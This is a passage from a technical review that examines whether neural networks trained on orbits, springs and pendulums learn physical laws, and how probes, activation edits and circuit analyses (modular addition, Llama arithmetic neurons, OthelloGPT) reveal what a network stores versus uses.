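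These results do not show that the network found the inverse-square law, because the researchers did not extract a formula from H and the separations ranged only from 0.5 to 1.5. Li, Yang and Allen-Blanchette (2026), in *Improving Hamiltonian Learning through Local Energy Decomposition*, point out that a network can obey Hamilton's equations and still represent the energy inaccurately. Researchers have also reduced the data they need to supply, and the network in *Velocity-Inferred Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2025) learned two-body orbits from noisy positions alone.

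Qin started from a different formulation of mechanics. The principle of least action assigns a number to each short piece of a path, and in the true path a tiny change to any one position leaves the sum of these numbers unchanged. If L(**r**ᵢ, **r**ᵢ₊₁) is the number for the piece between two successive positions, this condition is

∂L(**r**ᵢ₋₁, **r**ᵢ)/∂**r**ᵢ + ∂L(**r**ᵢ, **r**ᵢ₊₁)/∂**r**ᵢ = 0

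The equation contains only three successive positions, so once L is known, a program can use two of them to solve for the third. Qin trained a network with just two layers of 40 units to represent L, using simulated orbits of Mercury, Venus, the Earth, Mars, Jupiter and the dwarf planet Ceres.

All six training orbits were ellipses. Qin then launched imaginary bodies from the Earth's orbit at up to about 1.5 times the Earth's speed. The slower ones followed longer ellipses, and the fastest escaped from the sun. The predictions agreed closely with Newton's laws in every case, including the escape paths. This test closely resembles the forward push in the earlier worked example, where continuing the old ellipse gave the wrong answer.

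The predictions became less accurate beyond about 7 AU, and Qin notes that no training orbit had gone that far out. So the network had learned a rule that worked for unfamiliar speeds but was less reliable at unfamiliar distances. This is what one would expect if it had learned a good approximation of the sun's pull over the distances in its training data. A network that had learned the inverse-square formula would have stayed accurate at 8 AU.

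Lemos and colleagues did obtain the formula, and from real data. They took the positions and velocities of the sun, the planets and the larger moons from NASA's records, at half-hour intervals over 33 years, and kept the last three years for testing. Their model is a graph network, which treats each body as a point and each pair of bodies as a link. For every link, the same small neural network receives the arrow from one body to the other and one adjustable number per body, and it outputs a new arrow. The other body gets the exact opposite of this arrow, as Newton's third law requires. Then a version of his second law gives each body's acceleration:

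acceleration = sum of the arrows acting on the body / the body's number

Training adjusts the small network and the bodies' numbers together until the predicted accelerations match the observed ones. The researchers did not supply any forces or masses, but in this equation the arrows almost have to act as forces and the numbers as masses. The learned masses, relative to the sun's, differed from the true values by an average of 9.1 per cent.

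The researchers then ran symbolic regression on 500 of the small network's outputs. The search tested over a hundred million formulas, and the one with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity was Newton's:

**F** = −G M₁M₂ **r** / |**r**|³

They replaced the small network with this formula and refitted the masses, which reduced the average error to 1.6 per cent. The masses were least accurate for bodies that hardly affect any others, such as small outer moons. For the same reason, the planet's mass could not be determined in the original experiment.

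The formula predicted orbits more accurately than the network it came from. Lemos and colleagues add that the formula should hold at any scale, whereas the network is reliable only on data similar to its training data. So even here the compact law came from the symbolic search, which favours short formulas, and the network supplied the accurate forces that the search needed.

Symbolic regression also had a much better starting point than in Vafa and colleagues' experiment, where it fitted the final outputs of a fine-tuned network. Here it fitted a component that the model uses in every prediction, so the resulting formula describes a step in the model's own calculation. The researchers also made that step easier to learn by having the small network work with logarithms of the distance and the force, as in the earlier extrapolation example, and by rotating the solar system at random during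 training so that no direction in space was favoured.

### How much a context of two assumes

Liu and colleagues call their three changes minimal and argue that such biases "do not need to know that much about the underlying law". This is a fair claim when the changes are compared with the graph network. They did not build into the transformer any assumption that forces come in equal and opposite pairs, that the pull points towards the sun, or that it weakens with distance. Continuous coordinates and noisy histories would help with almost any kind of motion.

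Choosing a context length of 2 relies on knowing that the law is second-order, and Liu and colleagues say that this is where they got the idea. If the law fixed the velocity instead of the acceleration, one position would be enough, and a law that depended on more past positions would need a longer context. The choice also depends on GM being the same for every orbit, so that the network never has to infer it. In the original data, the stars' masses vary tenfold, so two positions do not determine the next one, and a context of two could not have produced accurate predictions.

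*Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) suggests that this one assumption matters a great deal. Gruver and colleagues used simulated pendulums and springs to find which part of the Hamiltonian design accounts for its success. They took an ordinary network that outputs rates of change and added only second-order structure, in which the velocity determines how the position changes and the network supplies the acceleration. This closed most of the gap between the ordinary network and the Hamiltonian one. On pendulums made of springs, the simpler network matched or slightly beat the Hamiltonian network.

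Energy conservation contributed little to the Hamiltonian networks' advantage, although it is usually given as the reason for it. Hamiltonian networks conserved the true energy no better than other networks whose predicted paths were equally accurate. Hamilton's equations keep the network's learned energy function, H, constant, but training matches only the slopes of H, so H can drift away from the true energy. Adding a penalty that pushed an ordinary network towards Hamiltonian structure brought no real benefit either. The Hamiltonian design kept an advantage mainly when the researchers described a system by the angles of its joints, because in those coordinates the energy is a much simpler function than the acceleration.

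If Gruver and colleagues are right, the most valuable part of the Hamiltonian design is its second-order structure, and a context of two provides something very close to it. Qin's method makes the same assumption, since each new position depends only on the two before it. Shortening a transformer's context takes very little code, but the choice of two relies on something physicists took a long time to learn, which is that acceleration is the quantity to explain.

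Liu and colleagues also relied on knowing Newton's law to identify the right context length. Researchers normally choose such settings by prediction error, and the context of 100 gives a lower error than the context of 2. Only by probing for force could they tell that 2 was the right length, and someone facing an unknown law would not have known to probe for it. The result might be different if the training data included pushes and passing bodies. A fitted ellipse fails in those cases, so a short context could then give the lower prediction error, and a researcher could choose it without already knowing the law.

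## Physical quantities a network stores and those it uses

Liu and colleagues called the transformer with a context of two positions "Newtonian" because a linear probe could read the force from its activations with an R² of about 0.999. Researchers fit a probe's weights after the network is trained, so the network may never compute the weighted sum that the probe computes. A quantity is decodable if a probe can read it from the activations, whereas the network uses it if changing it inside the network changes the output accordingly.

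### What a probe's score establishes

A probe's accuracy may partly reflect what the probe itself has learned, rather than what the network stores. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes on activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, to give each word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech labels, such as noun or verb. They also trained probes on a control task, which assigns each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels at random and keeps that label wherever the word occurs. A probe can only learn these labels by memorising which one goes with each word. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the part-of-speech labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

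| Probe | Accuracy on real labels | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network probe can learn almost any labelling, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The check can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second.

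Earlier researchers had already compared trained networks with random ones. Control tasks are still a standard check, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as the baseline for probe accuracy. Control tasks can also mislead. They would rate the method described in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) as the least selective, although another test suggested the opposite.

Memorisation is a minor worry for the force probes, because a linear probe has one weight per activation, too few to memorise random values for many thousands of positions. A more serious worry is that a probe on an untrained network might also score well. In Liu and colleagues' data GM is always 1, so the force depends only on x and y. Even a network with random parameters computes many different curved functions of x and y, and a weighted sum of those might fit the force quite closely. Liu and colleagues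 do not report the force probe's score on an untrained network. That baseline would show how much of the 0.999 score comes from training, though it would not easily explain why the score falls to 0.9 with a longer context.

None of these checks is about use. A network could pass all of them and still never do anything with the force.

### Swapping one quantity between two states

To test use, someone has to change the activations and see what happens to the output. Chih-Ting Liao and Xin Cao do this in *The Objective Decides* for conserved quantities, such as energy, that stay constant as a system moves. They fit a linear probe for the quantity and treat its weights as a direction in the space of activations. Then they take two states, a target s and a donor s′, and replace the target's component along that direction with the donor's:

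h(new) = h(s) + **u** ( **u**·h(s′) − **u**·h(s) )

Here h(s) is the list of activations for state s, and **u** is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. Suppose a layer has just two activations, with **u** = (0.6, 0.8), h(s) = (1, 2) and h(s′) = (3, 1). The component along **u** is 2.2 for the target s and 2.6 for the donor s′. The edit adds 0.4**u** to the target's activations, giving (1.24, 2.32). This raises the target's component along **u** to 2.6 and leaves the component perpendicular to **u** unchanged.

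The network then finishes its calculation from the edited activations and predicts one step ahead. Liao and Cao repeat this for many pairs of states and compute

τ = correlation between the change in the output and φ(s′) − φ(s)

where φ is the quantity, for example the energy. If τ is near 1, the output follows the donor's energy. They interpret a τ near 0 as a sign that the network ignores the energy. As controls, they repeat the swap along a random direction and along the direction of a probe fitted to shuffled values, and both should give about 0.

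They measure τ for the network's own prediction of the next state and for the output of a head. The head is a small extra network that they train to calculate the conserved quantity, or something equivalent, from the same frozen activations.

| System | Quantity | Probe R² | τ for the next state | τ for the added head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| Planet under an inverse-square force | Angular momentum | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
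| Kepler orbit | Energy | 0.80 | −0.02 | 0.39 |
| Kepler orbit | Angular momentum | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Poseidon-B (fluid flow) | Kinetic energy | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.85 |

For the pendulum, the head predicted the turning point, the largest angle the pendulum reaches. The pendulum is at rest there, so the angle and the energy determine each other. Liao and Cao tested Poseidon-B on 512 simulated flows. Other researchers had pretrained this 158-million-parameter model on equations such as those of fluid flow.

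They conclude that these networks store the energy but do not use it to predict the next state until training rewards them for doing so. Some of the reported results need careful reading. The second and third systems in the table obey the same force law, and both networks receive a position and a velocity, yet τ for angular momentum with the added head is 1.00 in one and 0.35 in the other. The paper calls the Kepler orbit chaotic, although two bodies under gravity move in regular ellipses. It also gives a τ of −1.02 for the momentum of two masses on a spring, but a correlation cannot be below −1. In a separate statistical check on the pendulum, a more cautious version of the estimate gave 0.17 for the head instead of 0.97, and the paper does not explain the difference.

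Liao and Cao also tested a wave on a 32-number grid. The R² of 0.99 that their summary lists for the wave's energy comes from a network trained to output the energy. In the network trained to predict the wave's next state, the R² was only 0.13, so that network hardly stored the energy in linear form. This is probably the better evidence for their claim that the training task matters, because here the task changed what the network learned.

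### Why the energy might seem unused

A network that receives the full state doesn't need the energy. For a pendulum of unit length, with angle θ, angular velocity ω and gravity g, the equations of motion are

rate of change of θ = ω  and  rate of change of ω = −g sin θ

The pendulum's energy, ½ω² − g cos θ, appears in neither equation of motion. These equations keep it constant, so a network that computes them correctly will conserve energy without calculating it. Likewise, a planet's acceleration under Newton's law depends on its position, so a program that follows the law step by step doesn't need to calculate the energy. The fact that a network doesn't use its energy direction is therefore not evidence that it lacks the force law.

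If anything, it would count against Kepler's method. The energy of a planet per unit of mass is

E = −GM / 2a

so it determines the semi-major axis, a, and through the third law the period. A network that predicted orbits by working out the ellipse would need a or something equivalent to it, and changing the stored energy should then change its predictions. At face value, the τ of −0.02 for the Kepler orbit fits a network that applies a local rule better than one that fits ellipses. This is what one would expect when the network receives the velocity directly and predicts only a short time ahead.

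But τ may be unable to detect the use of energy. The paper describes the measured output only as the coordinate of the prediction that is sensitive to the quantity. Suppose this coordinate is the pendulum's angular velocity, and the pendulum is at its lowest point with a speed of 1, moving right (+1) in half of the cases and left (−1) in the other half. The edit replaces its energy with that of a donor that would pass this point at a speed of 2. A network that used the energy to set the speed would change its predictions from +1 to +2 and from −1 to −2. These changes of +1 and −1 cancel, so τ is zero even though the edit doubled the predicted speed. Measuring the size of the change, or the energy of the predicted state, would avoid this problem.

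The results for other quantities fit this explanation. Momentum, unlike energy, has the same sign as the velocity, and its τ was far from zero. Liao and Cao turned this pattern into a rule. If a quantity is close to a weighted sum of the output coordinates, the swap moves the output for a purely algebraic reason, and they set such cases aside as confounded. If it has no linear relation to those coordinates, they expect a τ of zero. Because this rule predicts the result from the algebra alone, whatever the network does inside, there is reason to doubt that a τ of zero reveals much about the network.

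The high values in the last column are also weak evidence that the original network uses these quantities. Liao and Cao trained each head to calculate its quantity from the activations, so we would expect changing the part of the activations that encodes the quantity to affect the head. Each head is a new network added on top of the original, which stays frozen. The energy head's τ shows only that the probe found a direction from which energy can be calculated.

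A designer can make sure that a network uses energy by leaving it no other way to predict. Christou and colleagues did this with images of pendulums and springs. Their network works out the angle and velocity from two images, and a learned energy function then supplies the acceleration for every later step. Over 400 steps, the typical error in a simple pendulum's angle was 0.22 radians, compared with 0.88 for an ordinary network that predicts image features. However, the ordinary network was not trained on accelerations. When they tested a version that had no energy function but used the same training data and the same method of stepping forward in time, the advantage of the energy function depended on the system and the measure of error. They also found that a better readout of a physical quantity did not necessarily make long predictions more reliable.

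### Copies that a single edit misses

A network may store the same quantity in several places, and editing one copy leaves the others intact. In a minimal example from *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026), a layer stores a value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can still read y perfectly. If the rest of the network reads only the second copy, the deletion doesn't change the output, even though the network depends completely on y.

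Jiang found this in small networks of several designs. One task was to track whether the number of ones so far in a string of bits was odd or even, which is equivalent to the earlier light switch example. Another was to combine a sequence of rearrangements of three objects. Deleting the single direction the probe had found reduced the networks' accuracy on these two tasks by at most 4.9 per cent, which would normally count as evidence that they did not use the quantity.

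Jiang then deleted one direction after another, fitting a new probe each time, until no linear probe did better than chance or 100 directions had been deleted. Deleting all of these directions together reduced accuracy above chance by 78 to 98 per cent in nine of the ten combinations of task and design. Deleting equally many random directions reduced it by less than 4 per cent. The networks therefore did depend on quantities that had seemed useless when only one direction was deleted.

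Liao and Cao found a similar case when they varied the number of units in a pendulum network whose head outputs the energy or its equivalent. τ was 0.70 with 16 units and 0.19 with 64, although the probe's R² was 0.98 in both. Both networks must use the energy, since their task is to calculate it, so τ can be as low as 0.19 even when a network fully uses a quantity. Liao and Cao therefore treat their high values as lower limits. Their values near zero call for the same caution. Swapping 5 or 16 directions at once in the pendulum network had no more effect than swapping random directions, which makes hidden copies a less likely explanation there but does not test for cancelling signs.

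In Poseidon-B, the edit could have missed copies of the kinetic energy for a different reason. The model is a U-Net, which passes information through a narrow middle layer and also around it through direct connections. Liao and Cao made their main edit in the middle layer, so the later layers could still have received the kinetic energy, or the velocities that determine it, through the direct connections.

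### Twelve networks and one shortcut

According to *The Objective Decides*, the interchange test predicts which networks will fail outside their training conditions. Liao and Cao studied twelve networks trained on a task that a shortcut could solve. A probe could read the relevant quantity from all twelve with an R² of 1.00. For each network, they defined the deployment gap as τ for the added head minus τ for the network's own prediction.

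| Networks | Probe R² | Average gap | Accuracy outside the training conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six that relied on the shortcut | 1.00 | −0.13 | 0.14 |
| Six that did not | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 |

Across the twelve networks, the correlation between the gap and this accuracy was 0.97. If the result holds up, it matters for models trained on orbits, because a network with a perfect probe score can still fail almost completely on new cases.

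The correlation adds little to what the table shows. The networks form two groups, so there are effectively two data points, and any measure that differs clearly between the groups and little within them will correlate almost perfectly with accuracy. A stronger test would use networks that rely on the shortcut to different degrees and check whether the gap ranks them correctly.

The paper also does not describe the task, the shortcut, or how the training of the two groups differed, so readers cannot properly judge the comparison. Liao and Cao interpret the gap in two opposite ways. They advise other researchers to treat a large gap at a high R² as a sign that a network stores a quantity without using it, but here they treat a large gap as a sign that a network uses it. The perfect probe scores are the sounder part of the result, since they show that six networks could fail badly while a probe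 read the right quantity from them without error.

### An intervention for the orbital networks

Liu and colleagues did not edit any activations, so it is still unknown whether the network with a context of two uses the force in its calculations. An interchange test could answer much of this question, but a test for force needs a different design from a test for energy.

Force is one of the confounded quantities, so a probe on a late layer may be recovering it from the predicted position. An edit along the probe's direction would then change the output even if the network had never computed a force. The edit therefore has to be made early, at a layer where a probe can read the force but not yet the next position.

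The donor must also have a different force at the same place, which is impossible while GM is always 1. Researchers could train the network on orbits around stars of different masses and supply GM as an extra input. For example, the target could have GM = 1 and the donor GM = 1.5, both with the positions from the earlier worked example, (0.98007, −0.19867) and (1, 0).

| | Acceleration towards the sun | Next position by Newton's rule |
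|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 | (0.97993, 0.19867) |
| Donor | 1.5 | (0.95993, 0.19867) |
| Target with the force deleted | 0 | (1.01993, 0.19867) |

If the network calculates with force, replacing the target's force with the donor's should move its prediction inwards by 0.02, which is the change in acceleration times the square of the time step. This is a stricter test than a correlation, because Newton's rule fixes the size and direction of the change as well as its sign. After the edit, probes for GM and the two positions should still give the old values. Otherwise the edit has changed more than the force.

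Deleting the force should make the planet continue in a straight line. Following Jiang, researchers would have to remove every direction from which a linear probe can read the force, fit a new probe to confirm that it is gone, and compare the damage with that from removing random directions. If they found no effect, the network might still use the force, because later layers could recompute it from the positions and GM. Finding an effect could also be misleading, because an edit can change the output through a pathway that the network does not normally use, as in work by Makelov and colleagues that Jiang cites.

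Researchers should then edit the stored ellipse parameters in the same way. In a network with a context of 100, raising the stored semi-major axis should make the network predict motion along a larger orbit with a longer period. The names "Newtonian" and "Keplerian" currently describe which quantities probes recover most accurately. They would describe how the networks calculate if edits to the force changed the predictions only at a short context and edits to the ellipse only at a long one. Even then, a short-context network might have only a local approximation of the sun's pull and not the inverse-square formula.

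### Energy inside a language model

Similar questions arise for models not trained on physics. Song, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, gave the language model Qwen3-14B the positions of three masses joined by springs, written as text. In-context learning is learning a task from the prompt, with no change to the model's parameters. The prompt contained 32 to 512 past time steps. For each of the next 32 steps, the model received the true positions of two masses and predicted the position of the third. Its predictions improved with longer histories.

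Song and colleagues then looked for single activations that rise and fall with physical quantities. They found substantial correlations with the kinetic energy, the potential energy and the difference between the two. These correlations were strongest in the middle layers, and higher when the model predicted well than when it failed. They also found correlations with the total energy, but the evidence for these is weaker. The total energy is constant along each trajectory, so with 20 trajectories in each group, there were only 20 different values to match. Each layer has 5,120 activations. If activations vary mainly from one trajectory to another, the best of 5,120 random ones would reach a correlation of about 0.7 by chance. Song and colleagues compared the energy with random numbers, but the comparison is fair only if they kept the same random number throughout each trajectory, and they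 don't specify whether they did.

They tested only indirectly whether the network uses these quantities. They multiplied each activation's size by how strongly a very small change in it would affect the probability of the predicted digits. In the middle layers, groups of activations that correlated more with energy also tended to have a larger effect by this measure, but only when the predictions were good. Positions and velocities, which are closer to the input, generally showed no such pattern.

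This is evidence that the activations matter to the prediction, but it doesn't show that they matter because they encode the energy, since one activation can take part in many calculations at once. To show that, the researchers would have to change the encoded energy and check that the predicted motion changes to match, for example to a wider swing. Song and colleagues did not edit any activations because they considered it unclear how to construct a direction for a continuously varying quantity. One way to make such an edit is Liao and Cao's swap, which takes the new value from another trajectory.

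## Reading the computation: collections of rules and exact algorithms

Editing one quantity can show that a network uses it, but doesn't reveal the rest of the network's method. Some researchers have tried to work out whole methods by finding which parts of a network matter for a task and then what each part computes. In one network they found an exact algorithm, and in others they found thousands of units that each seem to follow their own small rule. Most of this work is on arithmetic and board games, but some is on masses and springs.

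### Addition as rotation

The clearest example of an exact algorithm comes from modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The numbers run from 0 to P − 1, and a sum that reaches P starts again from 0, so with P = 7, 5 + 4 gives 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task with P = 113. Each number was a separate token, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4.

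The trained network places numbers on a circle and adds them by rotation. It represents each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where the angle w is 2πk/P and k is a whole number called the frequency. It then combines the two numbers with the school formulas

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, the network gives every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others. Angles repeat after a full turn, so when P = 7 the angle for 9 is the same as for 2, and the network needs no separate step for starting again from 0.

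For example, in the sum 5 + 4 with P = 7 and k = 1, each unit is a seventh of a turn, or 51.4 degrees, so 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7 degrees. The formulas give a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of 0.97. These are the coordinates of the point at 102.9 degrees, the position of 2. The table shows the scores for this frequency and for k = 2.

| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
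| Score, k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score, k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Adding the second frequency widens the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. With P = 113 and a single frequency, the runner-up would score 0.998 against the right answer's 1, so the network needs several. It used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

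Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the prediction error considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70 per cent. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons (units whose activation is a single number) with short formulas in sines and cosines, and the accuracy did not change.

### From memorised answers to the algorithm

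The network did not use this algorithm at first. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 possible pairs, or about 3,800 sums. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the other pairs. Its accuracy on those pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this late improvement grokking.

The change inside the network was gradual. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its training sums and did not use the five frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, removing those frequencies harmed its answers on the training sums more and more, so the algorithm was forming even though accuracy on new sums had barely improved. The memorised answers then faded, and accuracy on new sums rose sharply.

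Grokking depended on weight decay, a training setting that shrinks a network's parameters unless they help to reduce the error. The rotation algorithm works with smaller parameters than the memorised answers do, so weight decay favours it. With weaker decay, grokking took much longer, and without any regularisation (constraints that discourage complicated solutions, such as weight decay) it did not happen. When Nanda and colleagues supplied enough training pairs, the errors on old and new sums fell together, with no long delay. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) reports that grokking also weakens as the number of inputs to add grows from two to five.

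Other networks solve the same task with different circuits. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that one-layer feedforward networks use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers (56 for P = 113), while one-layer transformers use far fewer. The paper argues that the different circuits nevertheless implement the same abstract algorithm.

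Modular multiplication seemed messier, because networks that learned it used all the frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the apparent mess to how researchers had analysed the networks. With P = 7, every number from 1 to 6 is the remainder when some power of 3 is divided by 7. For example, 3⁵ leaves 5 and 3⁴ leaves 4. Multiplying 5 by 4 therefore means adding the exponents, which gives 3⁹. The remainders repeat every six powers, so 3⁹ leaves the same remainder as 3³, which is 6. Once the numbers are arranged by exponent, multiplication becomes addition, and the paper finds that the network does it with a few frequencies. A computation can therefore look like a large collection of unrelated parts only because researchers have described it in unsuitable terms.

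### Arithmetic in language models

Language models learn arithmetic from general text, and the evidence on how they do it is mixed. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B, which has 32 layers and represents every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token. They gave it questions such as "226 − 68 =", replaced one component's activations with those from a different question, and measured how much the answer changed. A few attention heads (units that copy information between positions) brought the two numbers and the operation to the final position. Feedforward layers in the second half of the network then computed the answer. For each operation, about 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 3,200 in total, were enough to do this.

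Nikankin and colleagues plotted how strongly each of these neurons responded to every pair of numbers. They matched 91 per cent of the neurons to simple rules. Some neurons respond when a number or the answer falls in a certain range, some when it leaves a particular remainder when divided, and others when it has certain digits. The table lists four of the neurons for addition.

| Layer | When the neuron responds | Numbers it favours most |
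|---|---|---|
| 16 | The first or second number is below 100 | No clear pattern |
| 17 | A number leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5 | Mostly numbers ending in 2 |
| 31 | The sum is between 240 and 300, or its tens digit is 5 | 250 to 259 |
| 31 | The sum's tens digit is 6, especially if it ends in 64 | Numbers ending in 63 or 64 |

By these descriptions, all four neurons should respond to 182 + 82. One neuron in layer 31 favours numbers a little above 250, and the other favours numbers ending in 63 or 64, which together point to 263 or 264. Both 182 and 82 leave remainder 2 when divided by 5, so their sum leaves remainder 4 and must end in 4 or 9, which rules out 263. In the network, each neuron slightly raises the scores of many numbers rather than eliminating candidates, and the right answer scores highest because many neurons raise its score at once.

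To test this account, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy on questions that the rule applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95 per cent, and accuracy on other questions fell by less. They also picked neurons for each question using only its numbers and correct answer. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, while switching off randomly chosen important neurons reduced it much less. So the neurons matter for the kinds of question that their rules describe.

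With numbers up to 300, Llama3-8B got 97 per cent of additions right but only 84 per cent of multiplications. The questions it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, but these neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support. The failures therefore did not come from missing rules.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) gives a different account. It reports that language models represent a number as a helix, with one coordinate that grows steadily and others that repeat in cycles. The models then combine the helices for a and b into one for a + b, much as in modular addition. At some layers, a helix for a + b with only nine parameters fitted the activations better than a general statistical summary with 27 dimensions. The paper takes this as compelling evidence for the rotation algorithm in all three models it studied. The fit alone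 is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the answer is stored as a helix, which separate rules could also produce.

The two accounts may describe the same computation. A neuron that responds to one part of a circle with a period of 5 would look like a rule about remainders, and one that responds to part of the steady coordinate would look like a rule about ranges. Nikankin and colleagues accept that language models use such periodic features but think they are only part of the mechanism. To settle the question, researchers would have to determine whether the neurons combine as the trigonometric formulas require.

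### Over a thousand patterns on an Othello board

Othello has a short, exact rule for legal moves. The new tile must trap a straight run of the opponent's tiles between itself and another of the player's tiles. Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and two co-authors looked for this rule in a transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters, trained on sequences of random legal moves. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) reports that they found many local rules instead.

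The network uses some of these rules to work out who owns each tile. For example, if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are not empty, the network shifts its estimate towards that player owning B4, C4 and D4. This is often right, because the move may have captured the tiles in between, but later layers sometimes have to correct it.

Other rules recognise legal moves. The board has 1,036 patterns that make a move legal, each made up of a starting square, a direction and a number of opposing tiles. Karvonen and colleagues found 610 neurons that each detected a group of these patterns almost perfectly. In three layers, neurons tied to a single move covered 75 per cent of the patterns.

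Switching off these neurons had a smaller effect than in the arithmetic study. In layers 3 to 6, it lowered the probability of the corresponding move by only 1.5 percentage points on average. In the last layer it raised the probability by 15 points, so those neurons normally make legal moves less likely. The paper suggests this is because the training games contain random moves, so the best prediction spreads the probability evenly over all the legal ones. It also acknowledges that the network might contain a single compact algorithm as well as the rules identified.

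Some commenters on the post doubted that a transformer of this size could do much better. The obvious way to work out the board is to update it after each move, which can take 60 sequential steps, and the network has eight layers. Another board-game network does seem to do more than match patterns. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) that the chess program Leela Chess Zero represents the best future moves internally, and that in some positions its choice of move depends heavily on these representations.

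### A mass on a spring

A mass moving back and forth on a spring without friction is closer to an orbit. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, trained 25 small transformers to predict the mass's next position, x, and velocity, v, from earlier ones. The frequency of the motion, ω, and the time step, Δt, varied from one series to the next, so the networks had to infer what they needed from the earlier values.

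The researchers compared three standard numerical methods. A linear multistep method combines the states and rates of change from several past moments. A Taylor expansion starts from the current state and adds a limited number of correction terms. The matrix exponential method multiplies the current state by a 2 × 2 table of numbers that accounts for the whole time step exactly:

x(next) = x cos(ωΔt) + (v/ω) sin(ωΔt)

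v(next) = v cos(ωΔt) − ωx sin(ωΔt)

For short steps, the methods give nearly the same result. Suppose ω = 1 and the mass starts at rest at x = 1. After a step of 0.2, the exact position is 0.9801, and a Taylor expansion with terms up to the third order gives 0.98. After a step of half a cycle, the exact position is −1, but the same expansion gives −3.93. The time steps in the training data were as long as a full cycle, so an approximate method would often have failed.

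Each method depends on a characteristic quantity, such as the table of four numbers in the matrix exponential. Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether a probe could read this quantity, whether networks that encoded it better also predicted better, and how much of the variation in a layer's activations it explained. Then they replaced the activations with ones calculated from the quantity alone and counted how many of the 25 networks still predicted better than a constant guess.

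| Test | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well a probe reads the quantity | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation with the network's performance | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Share of the activations' variation explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Share of networks that survived the replacement | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

The matrix exponential did best on every test. When Kantamneni and colleagues calculated the activations for a different time step and put them into the networks, the predictions changed to match. The other two methods may score as well as they do only because their quantities are related to the matrix exponential. When the researchers generated artificial activations from the matrix exponential alone, the other methods' probe and variation scores were about the same as in the real networks.

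This evidence shows which table of four numbers the network uses more clearly than how it obtains them. The network may infer the frequency and then calculate the table from it, as the name "matrix exponential" suggests. A network could also pass the same tests by solving for the four numbers directly. Every step in a series multiplies the state by the same table, so two successive steps give four equations, enough to find all four numbers without using the physics of springs.

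It would also work for any system in which each value in the next state is a fixed weighted sum of the values in the current one. That would explain why transformers trained on springs with light friction, which oscillate as they come to rest, could also predict springs with heavy friction, which don't oscillate. Kantamneni and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks use a numerical method that suits both cases. However, their evidence about the method was much weaker for springs with friction. All three quantities together explained less than a quarter of the variation in the activations, so the networks may use some other method there.

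### What attention contributes

Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, started from the mathematics of attention to find out what a very small transformer can compute. A spring's next position is a weighted sum of its last two:

x(next) = a₁ x(now) + a₂ x(before)

A single attention head takes a weighted average of past inputs, with positive weights. The network can then multiply the result by a negative number, but this changes the sign of every term. One head therefore cannot give two past inputs coefficients of opposite sign.

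With a stiff spring (2,000 newtons per metre) and 25 measurements per second, a₁ is about −0.4 and a₂ is about −1. A network consisting of a single attention head reproduced this motion. With a softer spring (500 newtons per metre), a₁ is about 1.2 and a₂ is about −1, and the same network failed. A network with two heads succeeded because the heads' outputs could have opposite signs.

A single head of this kind could not even repeat a planet's last displacement, which requires coefficients of 2 and −1. Ordinary transformers avoid this limitation because they have several heads, feedforward layers and a direct connection that carries the latest input past the attention step.

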